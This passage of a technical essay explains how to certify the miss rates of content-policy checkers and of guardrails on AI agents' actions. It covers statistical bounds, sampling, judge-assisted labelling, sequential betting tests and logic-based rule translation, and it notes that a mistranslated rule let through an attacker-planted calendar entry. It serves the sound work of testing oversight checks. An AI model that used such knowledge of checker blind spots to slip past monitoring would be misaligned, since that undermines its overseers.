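A small test also often rejects good checkers. A checker that misses 1% of violations has a 45% chance of failing the 59-case test. A test that uses 124 violations and allows two misses gives the same guarantee but lowers this chance to 13%. A team that launches ten rules together and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold needs 104 violations of each rule, with no misses.

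### Finding violations when they are rare

As the last column shows, most of the effort goes into finding violations. Taking them from the cases the checker has already flagged would save effort but leave out every violation it missed.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend stratified sampling. A classifier sorts cases into groups by how suspicious they look, and people label a random sample from each group. The estimated number of violations in a group is its size times the share found in the sample. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, although a poor one saves few labels. Here is an example with a million images:

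| Group | Images | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 25,000 | 500 | 380 | 19,000 |
| Passed, but suspicious to a second classifier | 25,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 600 |
| Passed and unsuspicious | 950,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

With only 3,000 labels, the team estimates a miss rate of 600/19,600, or 3.1%. A guarantee takes more labels, because finding no violations among 1,500 images is still compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.2%. In the largest group, that rate would mean 1,900 missed violations and raise the overall miss rate to 11.6%. To lower the limit to 200 missed violations, people would have to label about 14,200 images from this group without finding a violation.

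Within each group, people can also pick the most suspicious cases for labeling more often, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes. Each case then counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x), its natural probability divided by its probability under the sampling plan. If the plan makes a case ten times as likely to be picked as its natural probability, that case counts one-tenth as much.

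Before a rule takes effect, there may be no real violations to collect, so teams often write them or have a language model do it. A bound on the checker's miss rate calculated from invented violations applies only to the population the writer draws from. If the invented cases represent 90% of real violations and the checker could miss all the others, a 5% bound on the invented cases becomes 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% on the real ones. Nobody can establish the 90% without real violations to compare.

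### A perfect score on 217 prompts

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a checker that reads prompts before they reach an AI coding agent and blocks those that contain passwords, personal data or confidential business information. (This checker is unrelated to PolicyGuard-4B.) It is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a 106-line written policy. Park, Kim and Shim refined the policy on separate data, froze it and their analysis code, and then ran the final tests once. The checker made no errors on 217 hidden prompts. On a second set of 927 prompts, it made 30 errors, missing 13 of 368 violations and raising 17 false alarms.

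From the first set alone, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/217), or 1.4%. The error rate on the second set was 3.2%. At that rate, 217 prompts in a row without an error would have a probability of

(1 − 0.0324)²¹⁷ ≈ 0.08%

or about 1 in 1,260. The 3.2% is itself an estimate, but allowing for that doesn't rescue the bound. If someone had split all 1,144 prompts at random into sets of these sizes, all 30 errors would have landed in the larger set only 0.17% of the time.

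The two sets therefore can't be independent draws from one source. The hidden prompts may have been easier, or the difference may come from how the prompts were made. Park and colleagues generated them from templates and kept each family of templates within one set, so that no test prompt was a near copy of one used to refine the policy. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes errors cluster. The 30 errors fall into eight types, including seven false alarms on questions about how to replace old passwords and keys. If each type came from one family, the chance of all eight landing in the larger set would be about (927/1,144)⁸, or 19%, which is not unusual. In that case, the 217 prompts provided much less information than 217 independent prompts would, and the 1.4% bound was not justified.

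Park and colleagues call the perfect score strong evidence against overfitting. The larger set supports a more modest claim, a miss rate of 3.5% with an upper bound of 5.6%, assuming its prompts are independent. Park and colleagues don't report how many prompts in the hidden set were violations, so that set gives no bound on the miss rate.

In their other experiments, rewriting the same policy in JSON, a structured data format, raised the miss rate from 3.5% to 7.3%. With the original policy text but Llama 3.1 8B as the checker, the miss rate was 35.9%. A team that changes the model or reformats the policy therefore needs a new test to certify the checker.

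### Using a model to save human labels

A language model acting as a judge can label far more cases than people can, but its labels may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to measure the bias and subtract it. To estimate the share of passed images that break the new rule, the team computes

(judge's share on N images) − (judge's share − people's share, both on n other images)

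with a 95% interval of ± 1.96 √( s²_diff/n + s²_judge/N ). Here s²_diff is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human one, and s²_judge is the variance of the judge's labels.

Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of 100,000 passed images as violations. People label another 2,000 and find 24 violations (1.2%). The judge flags 32 of the same 2,000 (1.6%), including 20 of the 24. It overestimates the violation rate by 0.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 1.1%, give or take 0.40 points. The human labels alone would give 1.2%, give or take 0.48 points.

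The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the judge's labels by a constant, and the estimate stays unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. In this example the best constant is 0.62, which narrows the margin to 0.34 points, about the same as 4,000 human labels would give without a judge.

Much larger savings are unlikely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model under test, ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. A much better judge could save more, but the team should then have a reason for not using it as the checker, probably that it is too slow or too expensive.

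The judge also has to work on the new rule. In a small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with 72.2% of the human labels for safety risk but recognised none of the 11 risky cases. The correction would keep the estimate unbiased even with such a judge, but using the judge would improve the estimate little or not at all. Like the two-standard-error rule, the interval is unreliable when people and judge both find no violations, so the team then needs the exact binomial bound.

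### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Teams like to look at results as they come in and stop once they are good enough. An ordinary 95% bound isn't valid when they do this, because each look is another chance to get a good result by luck. The simplest fix, described in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), divides the 5% error probability among all possible stopping points. This needs a lot of data. With the interval given in that paper, certifying a 5% miss rate takes about 4,200 violations even if the checker misses none.

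A betting test is much cheaper. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the miss rate is below u. After each violation it multiplies its wealth by

1 + b(u − m)

where m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and b is the size of the bet. If the true miss rate is u or higher, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The team can therefore look after every case, stop when its wealth reaches 20, and claim a miss rate below u with 95% confidence.

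With u at 5%, the largest possible bet is b = 1/0.95. Each catch then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, and a single miss reduces it to zero. The wealth passes 20 after 59 catches, so this bet gives the same result as the fixed test. With b = 0.5, a catch multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a miss multiplies it by 0.525. A flawless checker then needs 122 violations to pass instead of 59, but only about 26 further catches make up for each miss. A checker that misses 1% of violations needs roughly 170 on average and is certain to pass eventually.

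In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bet on a different quantity, the probability that the next case reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This suits a developer who can fix known failures and worries about unknown ones. New kinds of failure are common early in a test, so the method divides its stake among bets that start at different times.

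They tried it on records of AI coding agents, with the aim of bringing this probability below 10%. A language model supplied the reference labels, which stand in for human ones:

| Method | Reference labels used | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Judge corrected by prediction-powered inference | 896 | 8,943 |
| Judge that asks for a reference label when unsure | 3,297 | 6,291 |

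Prediction-powered inference cut the number of labels by 71% but nearly tripled the number of sessions. This is worthwhile when the system is inexpensive to run and reviewers are scarce. Using the judge to determine when help was needed took more labels than using no judge.

### Translating the new rule into known facts

All these methods need new labels for each new rule. A checker that first detects facts and then combines them with a formula can reuse much of its old evidence. Take the health website's rule against exposed genitals, with exceptions for medical and educational images:

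block if genitals AND NOT medical AND NOT educational

Suppose each of the three detectors errs on 1% of images. By the union bound, the checker errs on at most 3% of images, even if the detectors tend to fail together. This assumes that the formula means the same as the rule. If the formula disagrees with the rule on 2% of images even when given correct facts, the bound becomes 5%.

A low overall error rate can again hide missed violations, because a detector's errors may be concentrated on the images that violate the new rule. Only 2% of the site's images violate it, so a detector with a 1% overall error rate could be wrong on half of all violations, and three such detectors could together miss every one. To bound the miss rate, the team has to test the detectors on images that show exposed genitals and are neither medical nor educational. If each detector is wrong on at most 1% of those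 images, the miss rate is at most 3% plus the share of violations that the formula itself gets wrong.

Certification is much easier when people have labelled facts rather than verdicts. If they recorded the three facts for every image in the old calibration set, the team can use the formula to compute the labels under the new rule and then count the checker's misses. A set of 15,000 images from the site would contain about 300 violations of the new rule, enough to certify a 1% miss rate if the checker catches them all. The team would still need to check only the formula. But a ban on licence plates would require a new detector and new labels.

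*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies this approach to agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them in a logic that can express the order of events. It then splits vague rules into checkable ones and merges duplicates, and experts can correct the result. For each action, the system looks up the relevant rules, uses tools and small models to establish the facts, and checks the rules by running code. On its own benchmark, ShieldAgent was right in about 91% of cases, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o reading the whole policy and 82% for GPT-4o checking one rule at a time. ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

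The union bound doesn't cover ShieldAgent, however. Chen and colleagues found that treating every extracted rule as absolute could cause many false alarms, so they gave the rules weights learned from labelled or simulated data. An action that breaks a low-weight rule can therefore still go ahead. A new rule also has no labelled data to learn its weight from.

The rules in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) are absolute. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a policy into a logic program once. For each case, a smaller model extracts the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver works out the answer. On airline baggage fees, three larger models were right in 94% to 100% of cases with this method, but in no more than 38% when prompted with the policy itself.

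On income tax, all four models tested scored exactly 31%, which is still better than prompting. Since models of such different ability got identical scores, they probably share a fault, most likely in the translated program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. On workplace conduct rules, logic didn't consistently improve results, because the only difficulty is deciding whether a message is harassment, and the solver can't help with that.

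Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted defects when a language model turned customer-service policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. Of the candidate rules, 37% for an airline and 13% for a retailer could not work as written. One required users to log in before any action and so blocked the tools for logging in. After automatic repairs and rejections, the share of the agent's state-changing actions that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. In a separate banking test without attacks, the protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 79.2% to 70.8%.

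These automatic checks find rules that can't function, but they can't find a rule that functions and means something slightly different from the policy. In one test, such a rule let through a calendar entry planted by an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that no program can find every such mismatch, because a formula and a text are equivalent only if they agree in every situation, and the text is ambiguous. Proofs don't remove the difficulty either. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its checks on agents' actions are correct, but only relative to the formal policy and to inputs it assumes are true.

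Missing facts cause errors too. The checker in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) raised five false alarms in 599 records but missed 37 violations, some because it didn't track which documents the agent's information came from. A team can test its translation by having people judge cases under the written rule and comparing their verdicts with the formula's. If the verdicts agree on all 59 of 59 randomly chosen violations, the team can be 95% confident that the formula misclassifies fewer than 5% of violations.

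### Whose reading of the rule?

Counting a checker's misses means treating someone's labels as correct. Suppose two annotators agree on only 90% of cases under the new rule. As with two rules that give some cases opposite labels, the checker's error rates against the two annotators' labels add up to at least 10%, so they can't both be below 5%.

The team can still guarantee a low error rate against Ana's reading, if it states that the guarantee is for her reading. The guarantee for Ben's reading is much weaker. If Ana and Ben disagree on 10% of cases and the checker disagrees with Ana on at most 5%, it disagrees with Ben on at most 15%. Miss rates can differ more. If Ben sees 500 violations in a test set of 1,000 cases and Ana sees only 400 of those, a checker that misses 5% of Ana's violations could miss those 20 and the 100 that only Ben recognises, which is 24% of Ben's. The difference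 can be even larger when violations are rare. If two people each see violations in 2% of cases, they can agree on 96% of cases without sharing a single violation.

A guarantee can also cover only the cases on which both annotators agree. A test can support the claim that "the checker misses at most 5% of violations that both annotators recognise", provided the team also states how many cases it leaves out. Alternatively, the team can count a case as a violation if either annotator does. Certifying a low miss rate on that basis protects against violations under either reading of the rule, but it leads to more false alarms under each reading.

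Often one reading has authority, such as that of the person who wrote the policy, but that person has time for only a few cases. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use other labels in the meantime. Their paper is about language-model judges, but the formula also works for human moderators. To certify that the true share of violations among passed images is below a, the team compares the moderators' share with

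FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

where TPR is the share of the author's violations that moderators also call violations, and FPR is the share of other images that they wrongly call violations. With a = 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the limit is 1.89%. The team then subtracts a margin because both rates are estimates. If the author has labelled 1,000 compliant images, the margin is at least half a point, so a checker is likely to pass only if the true share is around 0.4% or lower.

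The law doesn't always specify whose interpretation of a rule counts as correct. Wei and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation but doesn't specify which labels to measure it against. A platform could choose labels that make its checker look more accurate.

### Launching before the evidence is complete

If a new law takes effect before the team has finished its tests, the checker can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people, although its error rate sets a minimum on how many it must leave. For example, if a platform receives 100,000 images a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, or about 100 full-time reviewers. If the checker leaves 10% of the images to people, about ten reviewers are enough.

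Reviewers also miss violations, so the platform's overall miss rate can exceed the checker's certified rate. Suppose 30% of violations go to reviewers, who miss 10% of them, and the checker misses 5% of the violations it decides alone. The platform then misses 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5% of all violations.

The transition can be short if a modest guarantee is enough. Finding 59 violations means labelling about 3,000 random images, which takes about 25 hours, so a few reviewers could do it in a day. A bound of 0.1% requires about 1,250 hours of labelling. Until that is finished, the team can widen the range of scores in which the checker decides alone, as long as each new range passes its own test.

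The team also has to decide what happens when the checker gives no usable answer. Park and colleagues' design blocks the prompt in that case, because a leaked password does more harm than a delay. On their larger test set, 93 of the 927 answers were not in the required format. Park and colleagues used a second method to read those answers, but strict blocking would have stopped all 93 prompts, whatever they contained.

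Reviewers must also see some of the images the checker passes. Li and colleagues' guarantees for imperfect labels likewise require every failure to have some chance of reaching a reliable labeller. If 2% of the platform's images are violations and the checker misses 5% of them, 100 violations get through each day. Auditing 1% of passed images takes one reviewer a full day and finds about one of the 100. If the miss rate jumped to 50%, the audit would find about ten a day and the team would notice almost at once, but about 1,000 violations would already have got through.
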